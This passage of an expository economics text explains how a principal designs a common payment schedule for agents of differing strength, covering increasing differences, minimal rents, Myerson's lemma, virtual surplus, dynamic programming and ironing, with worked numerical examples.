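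The example from the converse shows how the single-crossing property differs from increasing differences. Its three agents have extra costs of 4, 6 and 2 for action 2. Suppose the payments for actions 1 and 2 are fixed at 10 and 17. Moving from action 1 to action 2 then raises the agents' payoffs by 7 − 4 = 3, 7 − 6 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5. All three gains are positive, so everyone takes action 2 and the single-crossing property holds. But the gains do not rise with strength, so the payoff does not have increasing differences. If the principal cuts the payment for action 2 to 15, the gains fall to 1, −1 and 3. The middle agent then switches to action 1, and the single-crossing property fails.

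A change in payments shifts every agent's gain from choosing a higher action by the same amount. Single crossing restricts only the signs of the gains, and such a shift can reverse some signs and not others. Increasing differences restricts the order of the gains, which the shift does not change. The signs stay in the right order after every possible shift only if the gains themselves are in order. A result for a single fixed payoff therefore requires only single crossing, while a result for all payment schedules requires increasing differences in the weak form.

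Sarver proves the corresponding theorem for a decision maker who pays a price p for each unit of x. The objective f(x,s) − px satisfies single crossing for every price p if and only if f has increasing differences. In that setting, showing that increasing differences is necessary for choices to rise also involves varying the set of available choices, because a constant price per unit cannot single out two of them. With a payment schedule, the principal can single out two actions without varying the set, by paying well for those two and nothing for the rest.

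### Actions with several parts

Topkis and Milgrom and Shannon also allow the choice to have several parts, such as effort on two different tasks. The parts may then work against each other. Sarver gives an example that one can read as the payoff of an agent of strength s who puts effort x into one task and y into another:

3sx + (2 + s)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

Greater strength raises the return to both kinds of effort, but the term (x + y)² makes each task more costly the more the agent does of the other. For s between 2/5 and 4, the best choice is x = (5s − 2)/6 and y = (4 − s)/6. As s rises from 1 to 2, x increases from 1/2 to 4/3, while y, the agent's effort on the second task, decreases from 1/2 to 1/3.

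This is consistent with the monotone-action property, because an action counts as higher when the stronger agent's advantage from it is larger. Here an agent of strength s′ gets (s′ − s)(3x + y) more than an agent of strength s from the same pair of efforts. The higher action is therefore the one with the larger 3x + y, which increases from 2 to 13/3.

Milgrom and Shannon require a further condition, quasisupermodularity, to guarantee that every part of the choice rises. With two tasks, it means that if more effort on one task is worthwhile when effort on the other is low, it remains worthwhile when effort on the other is high. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, relax this condition for comparisons between just two decision problems, such as those of two decision makers. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem applies if both objectives are quasisupermodular,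 but Amir and Rietzke show that it is enough for a third, quasisupermodular objective to lie between them, even if neither of the two is quasisupermodular.

"Between" refers to single-crossing dominance. One objective dominates another if every move to a higher choice that is worthwhile under the second is also worthwhile under the first. In one application, Amir and Rietzke compare a tax on emissions with a subsidy for research when a polluting monopolist chooses both output and research spending. The firm's problem without either policy is the one in between. If that problem is quasisupermodular, the firm's best output and research spending are higher, in the strong set order, under the subsidy than under the tax.

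Their result makes no difference when a principal pays for actions in a single list, because a function of one number has no second component and so is always quasisupermodular. Amir and Rietzke combine the two requirements into one condition, which is equivalent to single-crossing dominance when choices are points on a line. They also define a stronger relation, under which every move to a higher choice gains at least as much under one objective as under the other. Applied to two agents' payoffs, this is the weak form of increasing differences, and adding the same payments to both payoffs preserves it.

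### What does not follow

Increasing differences do not guarantee that a stronger agent takes a strictly higher action. In the schedule of 12, 3 and 17, agents 1 and 2 both take action 1. If there are more agents than actions, counting the zero action, at least two agents must take the same one. Wolitzky cites a theorem by Edlin and Shannon that does give strictly higher choices, but it assumes strictly increasing differences, a payoff that is smooth in the action and a choice away from the edge of the range. A finite list of actions does not allow this smoothness. Even when actions vary continuously, agents of different strengths can all choose the same target if the payment jumps there, as Spence's more productive workers all choose the same amount of education.

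A stronger agent need not receive higher pay either. In the two-agent example of Xiao and colleagues, the best schedule pays the weaker agent 5 for action 1 and the stronger agent 3 for action 2. Pay can fall as the action rises because action 2 costs the stronger agent less than action 1. If higher actions cost the stronger agent more than lower ones, that agent will take a higher action only for higher pay. The stronger agent's payoff after costs is always at least as large as the weaker agent's, since copying the weaker agent's action would bring the same payment at a lower cost.

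The principal does not necessarily gain more from a stronger agent, either. A higher action need not bring a higher reward, and even if it does, the payment can rise by more than the reward. In the three-agent example, payments of 5, 0 and 16 lead agent 1 to take action 1 and agents 2 and 3 to take action 3. The principal keeps 10 − 5 = 5 from agent 1, the weakest, but only 20 − 16 = 4 from each of the others.

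The property compares different agents under the same schedule, so it does not imply that agents choose higher actions when pay rises. Suppose the principal in the three-agent example replaces payments of 2, 6 and 9 with 10, 10 and 12.

| | Payments 2, 6, 9 | Payments 10, 10, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes | Zero action | Action 1 |
| Agent 2 takes | Action 2 | Action 1 |
| Agent 3 takes | Action 3 | Action 1 |

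Every payment has gone up, but two of the three agents have moved to lower actions because the payment for action 1 rose most. Stronger agents still choose weakly higher actions under each schedule. The principal must raise the payment for each action by at least as much as the payment for the action below it to be sure that no agent has a reason to move down. This follows from Topkis's theorem, with the schedule as the parameter instead of the agent's strength. It holds whatever the agents' costs are, because each agent's costs are the same under both schedules and cancel when the two are compared.

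## What must the principal pay to obtain a given assignment of actions?

If costs obey increasing differences, the principal can only obtain assignments in which stronger agents take weakly higher actions. Conversely, for every such assignment, some payment schedule is incentive compatible. Xiao and colleagues prove this by working out the lowest payments that could induce the assignment and then checking that they do induce it.

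### The cheapest payments

Suppose the principal wants each agent i to take action j(i), where j(1) ≤ j(2) ≤ ... ≤ j(n) and any j(i) may be the zero action. Agent i's rent is R(i) = t(j(i)) − c(i,j(i)).

Agent 1 can always take the zero action, so R(1) must be at least 0. Agent 2 can copy agent 1. This would bring agent 2 the same payment as agent 1 at a lower cost, so agent 2 would end up with agent 1's rent plus the difference between their costs. In general, agent i has no reason to copy agent i−1 only if

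R(i) ≥ R(i−1) + [c(i−1,j(i−1)) − c(i,j(i−1))].

Applying this inequality to agent 2, then agent 3 and so on up to agent i gives

R(i) ≥ Σ [c(k,j(k)) − c(k+1,j(k))], summed over the weaker agents k = 1, ..., i−1.

The payment for j(i) must cover this rent as well as agent i's own cost, so it is at least

c(i,j(i)) + Σ [c(k,j(k)) − c(k+1,j(k))].

No schedule can obtain the assignment for less than this bound, whether or not the agents' costs have increasing differences. The cheapest candidate is therefore the schedule that sets each payment at the bound and pays 0 for any action that the principal wants nobody to take.

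If two neighbouring agents are assigned the same action, the formula gives both the same payment, as a common contract requires. The payments are equal because the stronger agent's cost is lower and its rent is higher by the same amount. The formula gives a payment of 0 for the zero action.

### Why it is enough to compare neighbours

The derivation used only n constraints, one for each agent. But each agent can choose among m actions and the zero action, which leaves m alternatives to the intended action, so incentive compatibility requires n × m constraints. Increasing differences guarantee that the lowest payments satisfying those n constraints also satisfy the others.

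The cost gap between agent k and the next stronger agent at action j is g(k,j) = c(k,j) − c(k+1,j). Under the cheapest payments, R(i) is the sum of g(k,j(k)) over all agents k weaker than i.

Take first an agent i who considers the action of a weaker agent k, perhaps many places below. Copying agent k would bring agent i

R(k) + g(k,j(k)) + g(k+1,j(k)) + ... + g(i−1,j(k)),

while the intended action brings

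R(k) + g(k,j(k)) + g(k+1,j(k+1)) + ... + g(i−1,j(i−1)).

The two sums contain gaps between the same pairs of agents. The gaps in the first sum are all at agent k's action, while those in the second are at the actions of agents k, k+1 and so on, which are at least as high. The proof needs increasing differences here to ensure that gaps grow with the action, which makes every term in the second sum at least as large as the matching term in the first. Agent i therefore does at least as well with the intended action.

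If agent k is stronger than agent i, copying agent k would bring agent i

R(i) − [g(i,j(k)) − g(i,j(i))] − ... − [g(k−1,j(k)) − g(k−1,j(k−1))].

Each bracket compares the cost gap between two neighbouring agents at agent k's action with their cost gap at a weakly lower action. Because costs have increasing differences, no bracket is negative, so agent i cannot gain by moving up either.

An agent's only other options are the zero action and actions for which the principal pays nothing, and these leave the agent with at most 0. Rents are never negative, because a stronger agent has lower costs, which makes every term in the rent formula nonnegative.

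### The three-agent example

Agents 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 4, 2 and 1 per unit of effort, and actions 1, 2 and 3 require 1, 2 and 4 units. Suppose the principal wants agent 1 to take action 1, agent 2 to take action 2 and agent 3 to take action 3.

Agent 1's cost for action 1 is 4, so the principal must pay 4 for action 1. Agent 2 could take action 1 at a cost of 2 and keep 2, so the principal must pay 6 for action 2, which covers agent 2's cost of 4 and a rent of 2. Agent 3 could take action 2 at a cost of 2 and keep 4, so the principal must pay 8 for action 3, which covers agent 3's cost of 4 and a rent of 4.

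The payments are 4, 6 and 8, and the rents are 0, 2 and 4. The principal keeps 10 − 4 = 6 from agent 1, 15 − 6 = 9 from agent 2 and 20 − 8 = 12 from agent 3, or 27 in total. This table gives every agent's payoff from every action:

| | Zero action | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent 1's payoff (intended: action 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Agent 2's payoff (intended: action 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
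| Agent 3's payoff (intended: action 3) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No agent can do better than with the intended action, but each is indifferent between it and the one just below. The principal needs all three agents to choose the higher action. They do so under the usual convention that agents break ties in the principal's favor, because the principal keeps more from each higher action, from the zero action up to action 3. Payments of 4.01, 6.02 and 8.03 would remove the ties and earn the principal 26.94.

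With other rewards, the convention may change what the agents do. If action 2 brought the principal only 11, the principal would keep 5 from it and 6 from action 1. Agent 2, who is indifferent, would then take action 1. Because the principal gains from this change, Xiao and colleagues state their result as a guarantee that the principal earns at least as much under these payments as the intended assignment would bring.

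### Who causes the rents

An agent's rent depends on weaker agents' actions, not on its own action. Agent 3's rent of 4 is the cost gap of 2 between agents 1 and 2 at action 1 plus the cost gap of 2 between agents 2 and 3 at action 2. It would still be 4 if agent 3 took action 2 instead of action 3.

Suppose the principal now wants agent 1 to take action 2 as well. The payment for action 2 must then be 8, agent 1's cost. Agent 2 also receives 8 for action 2, at a cost of 4, so agent 2's rent rises from 2 to 4. Agent 3 could take action 2 at a cost of 2 and keep 6, so agent 3's rent rises from 4 to 6 and the payment for action 3 must be 10. Raising agent 1's action increases both of the other rents by 2 because the cost gap between agents 1 and 2 is 4 at action 2 and only 2 at action 1.

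In general, the gap g(k,j(k)) enters the rent of every agent stronger than k, so the principal pays it n − k times. The total rent is

Σ (n − k) g(k,j(k)), summed over k = 1, ..., n−1.

In the example, moving agent 1 to a higher action brings the principal an extra reward of 5 and costs agent 1 an extra 4. The principal would gain 1 if rents stayed the same, but she also has to pay 4 more in rent, so her total earnings fall from 27 to 24. The best assignment therefore depends on how each agent's action affects the rents of others. The strongest agent's action raises nobody's rent, because there is no stronger agent to copy it.

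The formula also determines how pay changes between one agent's action and the next:

t(j(i+1)) − t(j(i)) = c(i+1,j(i+1)) − c(i+1,j(i)).

The difference in pay equals the stronger agent's added cost of taking the higher action instead of the weaker agent's action. If the higher action costs the stronger agent less, the principal pays less for it by the same amount, which is why the payments in Xiao and colleagues' two-agent table are 5 and 3.

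### Myerson's lemma

Economists know this kind of result best from auctions. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, considers a seller with one object and several bidders, each of whom knows privately what the object is worth to them. Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v gets the object, and U(v) the bidder's expected payoff. According to Myerson's lemma, bidders are willing to take part and to report their values truthfully if and only if Q never falls as v rises and

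U(v) = U(a) + ∫ Q(s) ds, integrated from a to v,

where a is the lowest possible value and U(a) is at least 0. Q plays the part of the assignment of actions, and the integral plays the part of the sum in the rent formula.

The proof compares two possible values, s and a higher value v. A bidder with either value could report the other, and ruling out both lies gives

(v − s)Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)Q(v).

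The same comparison between neighbouring agents in the contract problem gives

g(i,j(i)) ≤ R(i+1) − R(i) ≤ g(i,j(i+1)).

The lower limit keeps the stronger agent from copying the weaker one, and the upper limit keeps the weaker agent from copying the stronger one. In the three-agent example, each difference in rent must lie between 2 and 4. The principal pays least when both differences are 2. With payments of 4, 7 and 10, both differences are 3. The assignment is the same and agent 1 still gets no rent, but the principal earns only 24.

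Myerson's bidders can have any value in an interval. As v and s move closer together, the two limits converge and leave only one possible payoff for each value. Myerson concludes that two auctions bring the seller the same expected revenue if they award the object in the same way and give bidders with the lowest value the same payoff. This does not hold with a finite number of types. Alon and colleagues point out that payments then only have to lie within a range, and the principal picks the best ones in it.

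Archer and Tardos (2001), in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, adapt the lemma to agents who have a private cost per unit of work. Let w(b) be the work assigned to an agent whose cost per unit is b. The agent reports this cost truthfully under some payments if and only if w never rises with b. If the area under w is finite, the principal can pay

b × w(b) + ∫ w(u) du, integrated over all costs u above b.

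The principal must pay each agent the agent's own cost plus the area under the graph of w for all weaker types. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) shows the corresponding picture for auctions, where the buyer pays the value of what they get minus an area under the curve.

The same formula gives the payments of 4, 6 and 8. With these payments, types with a cost per unit of up to 1 do 4 units of work, those between 1 and 2 do 2 units, those between 2 and 4 do 1 unit, and those above 4 do none. Agent 3 has a cost per unit of 1, so its own cost is 4 × 1 = 4. The area is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the agent's payment is 4 + 4 = 8.

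Both versions of the lemma assume that the principal or seller can enforce the assignment directly. Alon and colleagues show that a weakly increasing assignment may be impossible to implement if the principal sees only a noisy outcome.

### Rochet's condition

Myerson's lemma requires a ranking of types from weak to strong. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) gives a condition that needs no ranking. In the contract problem, this condition means that an assignment is implementable if and only if the agents cannot lower their total cost by exchanging their assigned actions.

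One half of the proof works like that of the monotone-action property. Suppose that agent 1 would not gain by switching to agent 2's action, agent 2 would not gain by switching to agent 3's, and agent 3 would not gain by switching to agent 1's. When these three constraints are added, the payments cancel, so the total cost is no higher than it would be if each agent took the next one's action. The same holds for a cycle of any length, which is why economists call the condition cyclical monotonicity. The harder half is to show that suitable payments exist whenever no cycle lowers the total cost.

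In the three-agent example, the intended assignment costs 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The other five ways of dividing the three actions among the agents cost between 14 and 21. Under increasing differences, whenever a stronger agent has a lower action than a weaker one, swapping their actions reduces their total cost, so the assignments that pass Rochet's test are the weakly increasing ones. Rochet (2024) states this equivalence for one-dimensional types in general in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*.

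Rochet also gives a formula for the lowest possible rents that does not assume any ranking. Imagine a path that starts from a fictitious agent who takes the zero action and has no rent, passes through some of the real agents and ends at agent i. Each step from one agent to the next adds the amount by which the first agent's action would cost the next agent less. Agent i's minimal rent is the largest total that any such path can reach. For agent 3, the paths without backward steps are:

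- straight to agent 3, with a total of 0;
- through agent 2 only, with a total of 4 − 2 = 2;
- through agent 1 only, with a total of 4 − 1 = 3;
- through agent 1 and then agent 2, with a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

The longest path is the one with the largest total, and that total is the rent from before. When costs obey increasing differences, adding an agent of intermediate strength to a path never lowers its total, because the new agent splits one step into two and the second measures the cost gap at an action at least as high as before. Andelman and Mansour (2006), in *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents*, prove a general version of this step that allows discrete outcomes. They need somewhat less than increasing differences everywhere. For any two types, it is enough that extra strength is worth at least as much under the stronger type's outcome as under the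 weaker type's, either at all strengths above the weaker type's or at all strengths below the stronger type's.

### When do local constraints suffice?

Economists often solve such problems by considering only small lies, in which an agent imitates a similar type, and checking the large lies at the end. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, shows that in settings with payments, ruling out small lies is enough to rule out all the others if an agent's payoff is linear in the type and the set of possible types is convex. In the contract problem, convexity means that if two lists of costs are possible, so is every weighted average of them.

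The proof moves in small steps along the straight line from one type to another and adds up the constraints. Along such a line, the cost gaps between any two types are multiples of the same list of numbers. If the actions are ordered by that list, the types on the line satisfy the weak form of increasing differences. Different lines may require different orders, so the types as a whole need not have a common ranking. Carroll's theorem does not cover a finite list of agents, because such a list is not convex, but increasing differences make up for the missing types in between.

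Carroll also stresses that the local constraints must hold in both directions, so that no type gains by imitating a nearby type and no nearby type gains by imitating it. Under a rule that gives everyone whichever of two options they like less, nobody gains from a sufficiently small lie, because people with similar enough tastes get the same option. But anyone who prefers one option to the other would gain from a large lie.

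The constraints against copying the next weaker agent are enough alone only when they hold with equality, as they do under the cheapest payments. For any other schedule, one must also check that no agent wants to copy the next stronger one. In the three-agent example, payments of 4, 9 and 11 give no agent a reason to copy the next weaker one, but agent 1 would take action 2, which pays 9 and costs 8.

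## How is the best common contract found?

Under increasing differences, the principal can search over weakly increasing assignments instead of payment schedules. The principal finds the lowest payments that implement each assignment, then picks the assignment that leaves the most after those payments. The economists Rochet and Chone describe the same two steps for contracts with private types: first compute the agent's expected rent for each allocation, then find the allocation with the largest surplus net of that rent.

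### Virtual surplus

The principal earns the total reward minus the agents' costs and rents. Charging each agent i for the rents that its action causes, which go to the n − i stronger agents, turns the principal's payoff into a sum with one term per agent:

Σ φ(i,j(i)), summed over i = 1, ..., n,

where

φ(i,j) = r(j) − c(i,j) − (n − i)[c(i,j) − c(i+1,j)].

The quantity φ(i,j) is the virtual surplus of agent i at action j. It equals the reward minus both the agent's cost and the extra rent that the principal must pay all stronger agents because of this action. The rent term is 0 for the strongest agent, and all terms are 0 for the zero action.

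In the three-agent example, the surplus (reward minus cost) and the virtual surplus are as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's surplus | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent 1's virtual surplus | 2 | −1 | −12 |
| Agent 2's surplus | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Agent 2's virtual surplus | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Agent 3's surplus and virtual surplus | 9 | 13 | 16 |

For instance, if agent 1 takes action 2, the surplus is 15 − 8 = 7. But the cost gap between agents 1 and 2 at that action is 4, and agents 2 and 3 each collect it, which leaves 7 − 2 × 4 = −1.

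When costs have the product form, as here, the rent acts like an increase in the agent's cost per unit of effort, from a(i) to

a(i) + (n − i)[a(i) − a(i+1)].

The agents' costs per unit are 4, 2 and 1, and their virtual costs per unit are 8, 3 and 1. Laffont and Martimort derive the corresponding virtual cost for a supplier whose cost per unit θ can take any value in an interval. The principal should order output until its marginal value equals θ + F(θ)/f(θ), where F(θ) is the probability that the supplier's cost is below θ and f(θ) is the density at θ. The ratio F(θ)/f(θ) measures how many stronger types there are for each type at θ, just as n − i counts the agents stronger than agent i in a list.

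If the principal faces one agent whose types have unequal probabilities p(1), ..., p(n), the virtual surplus becomes

p(i)[r(j) − c(i,j)] − [p(i+1) + ... + p(n)][c(i,j) − c(i+1,j)].

In the two-agent table of Xiao and colleagues, let p be the probability that the agent has agent 1's costs. Action 1 then has a virtual surplus of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 for that type. This is negative when p is below one quarter, so the principal no longer induces the weaker type to take action 1.

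### The dynamic programme

The principal now has to find the weakly increasing assignment with the largest total virtual surplus. With three agents and three actions plus the zero action, there are only 20 such assignments, but with 20 agents and 20 actions plus the zero action, there are about 138 billion. The problem is NP-complete for arbitrary costs, but under increasing differences Xiao and colleagues solve it quickly with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers.

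Let OPT(i,j) be the largest total virtual surplus obtainable from agents 1 to i if none of them takes an action above j. To compute OPT(i,j+1), Xiao and colleagues consider how many of these agents stay at action j or below. If k agents do, they must be the weakest k, and agents k+1 to i all take action j+1. The best choice of k gives

OPT(i,j+1) = max over k = 0, ..., i of [OPT(k,j) + φ(k+1,j+1) + ... + φ(i,j+1)],

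starting from OPT(i,0) = 0. There are n × m values to compute, and each requires a comparison of up to n + 1 cases, so the running time is O(n²m): it grows no faster than n²m.

A shorter recursion is possible, because it is enough to look at agent i alone. If agent i takes an action below j, all the weaker agents do too, and the best total is OPT(i,j−1). If agent i takes action j, the weaker agents can take any weakly increasing actions up to j, and the best total is OPT(i−1,j) + φ(i,j). Therefore

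OPT(i,j) = max{OPT(i,j−1), OPT(i−1,j) + φ(i,j)},

with OPT(i,0) = OPT(0,j) = 0. Each value now takes one addition and one comparison, so the running time falls to O(nm). With 1,000 agents and 100 actions, that means about 100,000 steps instead of something on the order of 100 million. Reading the table of costs already takes n × m steps, so there is little left to save.

Here are the values for the three-agent example.

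| | No action above 0 | No action above 1 | No action above 2 | No action above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 18 | 24 | 27 |

The best total is 24 if agent 3 stays below action 3, and 11 + 16 = 27 if it takes action 3. The last entry is therefore 27, and agent 3 takes action 3. We then work backwards to find the other agents' actions. The 11 for agents 1 and 2 first appears under action 2, as 2 + 9, so agent 2 takes action 2. The 2 for agent 1 first appears under action 1, so agent 1 takes action 1. The best assignment is (1, 2, 3), for which the cheapest payments are 4, 6 and 8.

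With these payments, the principal earns exactly 27. An indifferent agent cannot raise this total by switching to an action the principal prefers, because the agents' new actions would also form a weakly increasing assignment, and no such assignment earns more than 27.

Statisticians face a similar problem in isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing sequence to a list of data points. *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming* (2026) gives a recursion of the same kind, following a 2019 suggestion by Rote. The smallest total error for a sequence ending at a given value is the error at that value plus the smallest total error of any earlier sequence that ends no higher. In the contract problem, OPT(i,j−1) stores the corresponding best result so far, so the algorithm never has to search the lower actions again.

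### Why weaker agents take less than the efficient action

The efficient assignment maximises total surplus. In the example it is (2, 3, 3), with a surplus of 7 + 12 + 16 = 35. Under the best contract, agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2, each one step below the efficient level, while agent 3 still takes the efficient action, 3.

| | Efficient assignment (2, 3, 3) | Best contract (1, 2, 3) |
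|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | 35 | 33 |
| Total rent | 12 | 6 |
| Principal's earnings | 23 | 27 |

To get the efficient assignment, the principal would have to pay 8 for action 2 and 12 for action 3, which leaves agent 2 a rent of 4 and agent 3 a rent of 8. Lowering the two weaker agents' actions reduces surplus by 2 but saves the principal 6 in rent.

The best contract never puts any agent except the strongest above that agent's efficient action. Efficient actions are weakly increasing in strength, because the surplus r(j) − c(i,j) is what agent i would get if every action paid its full reward, so the monotone-action property applies. Suppose some agents are above their efficient actions, and each is moved down to the efficient one. Every agent then has the lower of its original and efficient actions. Both are weakly increasing in strength, so the new assignment is too. The agents who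 moved create at least as much surplus as before and cause less rent, except the strongest agent, who causes none.

The strongest agent causes no rent, so the principal has no reason to lower that agent's action. The other agents' actions don't prevent the strongest agent from acting efficiently, since they are at or below those agents' own efficient actions, which are no higher than the strongest agent's. There is therefore always a best contract in which the strongest agent takes an efficient action, a result economists call "no distortion at the top".

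When there are only a few actions to choose from, the weaker agents' actions may also be undistorted. In the two-agent table of Xiao and colleagues, agent 1's virtual surplus is 2 for action 1 and −6 for action 2, so agent 1 takes action 1, which is the efficient action for that agent.

If actions vary continuously, a weaker type's action is almost always below the efficient level. Mussa and Rosen (1978) explain why in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, using a monopolist who sells a good in several qualities and cannot tell which buyers care most about quality. The keen buyers correspond to the stronger types, and quality corresponds to the action. If the seller offers the less keen buyers their efficient quality, the last bit of quality is worth just what it costs, so a small cut loses almost nothing. But the cut makes the lower quality less attractive to the keen buyers, so the seller can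 raise the price of the higher quality in proportion to the cut. A small enough cut is therefore always profitable. The best size for the cut depends on how many buyers of each kind there are, and if the less keen buyers are few, the seller may do better not to serve them at all.

In one of their examples, tastes are spread evenly over an interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 1, a buyer of taste θ values quality q at θq, and a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make. The efficient quality for that buyer is then θ. The monopolist sells quality 2θ − 1 to buyers with θ above one half, and nothing to the others. A buyer with θ = 0.75 gets quality 0.5, and a buyer with θ = 1 gets the efficient quality of 1.

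### When the agents cannot be treated separately

The three-agent example did not need the dynamic programme. Virtual surplus is largest at action 1 for agent 1, action 2 for agent 2 and action 3 for agent 3, so choosing the best action for each agent separately already gives a weakly increasing assignment. This shortcut can fail even with a single action. Suppose the action brings a reward of 43.

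| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Surplus | 13 | 18 | 38 |
| Virtual surplus | 3 | −2 | 38 |

The costs obey increasing differences, because with one action the gaps only have to be positive. Choosing agent by agent, the principal would hire agents 1 and 3, skip agent 2 and earn 41. No schedule can do this. Agent 1 needs a payment of 30, and at that payment agent 2 gains 5 by working. The principal has three options worth considering:

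- pay 5, hire agent 3 and earn 38;
- pay 25, hire agents 2 and 3 and earn 2 × 18 = 36;
- pay 30, hire all three and earn 3 × 13 = 39.

The principal earns the most by hiring everyone. The virtual surpluses are the differences between these totals. Hiring agent 3 raises earnings by 38, also hiring agent 2 lowers them by 2, and then hiring agent 1 raises them by 3. Agent 2 brings in a surplus of 18, but the principal must then pay agent 3 another 20. Once the payment is 25, it has to rise by only 5 to attract agent 1. Virtual surpluses resemble a monopolist's marginal revenue, a connection that *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) credits to Bulow and Klemperer.

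Mussa and Rosen's seller is in the same position. If marginal revenue is low for a middle group of buyers, the seller cannot exclude them without also excluding everyone with a weaker taste for quality, and this may lose more profit than it gains.

The problem in the example is the uneven spacing of the agents. Agent 2 is only slightly stronger than agent 1 but much weaker than agent 3, so agent 2's action causes a large rent. If the action takes one unit of effort, the virtual costs per unit are 40, 45 and 5 for agents 1, 2 and 3, so agent 2 looks more expensive to the principal than agent 1.

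A test shows when choosing agent by agent is safe. For any agent i below n − 1, subtracting the virtual surplus of agent i from that of agent i+1 gives, with g(i,j) again the cost gap between agents i and i+1 at action j,

φ(i+1,j) − φ(i,j) = (n − i + 1)g(i,j) − (n − i − 1)g(i+1,j).

For the last pair, i = n − 1, the difference is 2g(n−1,j). If these differences grow from each action to the next, starting from the zero action, Topkis's theorem guarantees that the separate choices are weakly increasing. In the three-agent example, the differences are 5, 10, 20 for the first pair and 2, 4, 8 for the second. In the single-action example, the difference between agents 1 and 2 falls from 0 at the zero action to −5, so the test fails. With three agents, the test fails only if some step up in action adds more than three times as much to the gap between agents 2 and 3 as to the gap between agents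 1 and 2. In this example, the step adds four times as much. The separate choices may still be in the right order when the test fails, because their order also depends on the rewards.

The best contract depends on the types' probabilities as well as the spacing of their costs. Laffont and Martimort analyse a supplier with three evenly spaced costs and find that the principal should order the same quantity from the two weaker types if the middle type's probability is less than the product of the other two probabilities. If the types are equally likely, the principal should order different quantities from them, because 1/3 is more than 1/9. If the middle type has probability 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, the two weaker types should get the same order, because the product is about 0.2. For a continuum of types, the principal has no need to give different types the same order if F(θ)/f(θ) never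 falls as the cost θ rises. This is the monotone hazard rate property, and Laffont and Martimort note that most standard single-peaked distributions have it.

### Bunching and ironing

When the separate choices are in the wrong order, the best contract gives some neighbouring types the same action, which economists call bunching. In the single-action example, all three agents work for the same payment, although agent 2's virtual surplus is negative.

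The best common contract for a bunch depends on the average virtual surplus of its members. Mussa and Rosen show that if the seller offers a group of buyers one quality, the average marginal revenue over the group equals the marginal cost of that quality, even though the two differ for individual buyers. In the single-action example, agents 1 and 2 have virtual surpluses of 3 and −2, an average of 0.5, so the principal gains by hiring both. If the reward were 42, their virtual surpluses would be 2 and −3, an average of −0.5. The principal would then earn 37 by paying 5 and hiring only agent 3, compared with 36 from hiring everyone.

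Myerson turned this averaging into a general procedure for auctions, now known as ironing. Applied to the single-action example, it has three steps:

1. Add up the virtual surpluses from the weakest agent to the strongest. The running totals are 0, 3, 1 and 39.
2. Plot the totals and draw the highest convex curve that never rises above them. It runs straight from 0 to 1 over the first two agents, passing below the total of 3, and then straight from 1 to 39.
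3. Replace each agent's virtual surplus by the slope of the curve. The ironed values are 0.5, 0.5 and 38.

The ironed values never fall as strength rises, so the principal can again choose agent by agent. All three values are positive, so all three agents work. The assignment that is best under the ironed values is also best under the original ones, because ironing never understates what a feasible assignment earns and is exact when the agents in a bunch are treated alike. For example, hiring only agents 2 and 3 appears to earn 38.5 after ironing but really earns 36, while hiring all three earns 39 with either the ironed or the original values.

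In Myerson's auction, the seller gives the object to the bidder with the highest ironed value, or keeps it if no ironed value exceeds what the object is worth to the seller. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, adapt this procedure to a principal who has one task and several agents, each with a finite list of possible types. The types differ in the cost of effort and the chance that effort succeeds, but an agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of the two, so the types can still be ranked on a single scale. The principal assigns the task to the agent with the largest positive ironed value, or to nobody if there is none.

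For a common contract with several actions, ironing is simple if costs have the product form, because the principal can average the virtual costs per unit once and use the result for every action. With other costs, two agents' virtual surpluses may be in the right order at one action and in the wrong order at another. The dynamic programme doesn't need a separate ironing step, because it compares only weakly increasing assignments and finds any bunches as it does so.

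### Bunching with a continuum of types

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, solve the problem for continuous types and actions. They subtract the rents from the principal's objective to get a "surrogate" welfare function, the counterpart of the virtual surplus, and maximise it separately for each type. If the resulting curve of actions never falls as the type rises, it is the solution. Otherwise, the solution follows the curve except on a finite number of intervals, where it is flat.

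Each flat stretch is a horizontal line from the rising part of the curve before a peak to the rising part after it. If the line is too low, the principal would gain by raising the action of everyone on it, and if it is too high, by lowering everyone's action. At only one height do the gains and losses from a small change cancel out over the whole stretch, which is again the averaging rule of Mussa and Rosen. If two peaks are so close that separate lines would put the actions in the wrong order, a single longer line covers both.

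Guesnerie and Laffont also describe a case in which the flat stretch covers every type. A planner assigns labour to a worker-managed firm whose productivity only its workers know. The workers want the highest possible income per worker. When productivity multiplies output, efficiency requires more labour for a more productive firm, but an additional worker also dilutes income per head more in such a firm. The planner can therefore implement only assignments in which labour never rises with productivity, and the best of these gives every firm the same amount of labour. This conflict cannot arise under a common contract, because an action brings the same reward whoever takes it, so some payments can always implement the efficient assignment.

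## What goes wrong when the condition fails?

When costs do not satisfy increasing differences, there may be no way to order the actions so that stronger agents always choose weakly higher ones. Here is an invented example with three agents and two actions, A and B.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to agent 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost to agent 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Cost to agent 3 | 1 | 2 |
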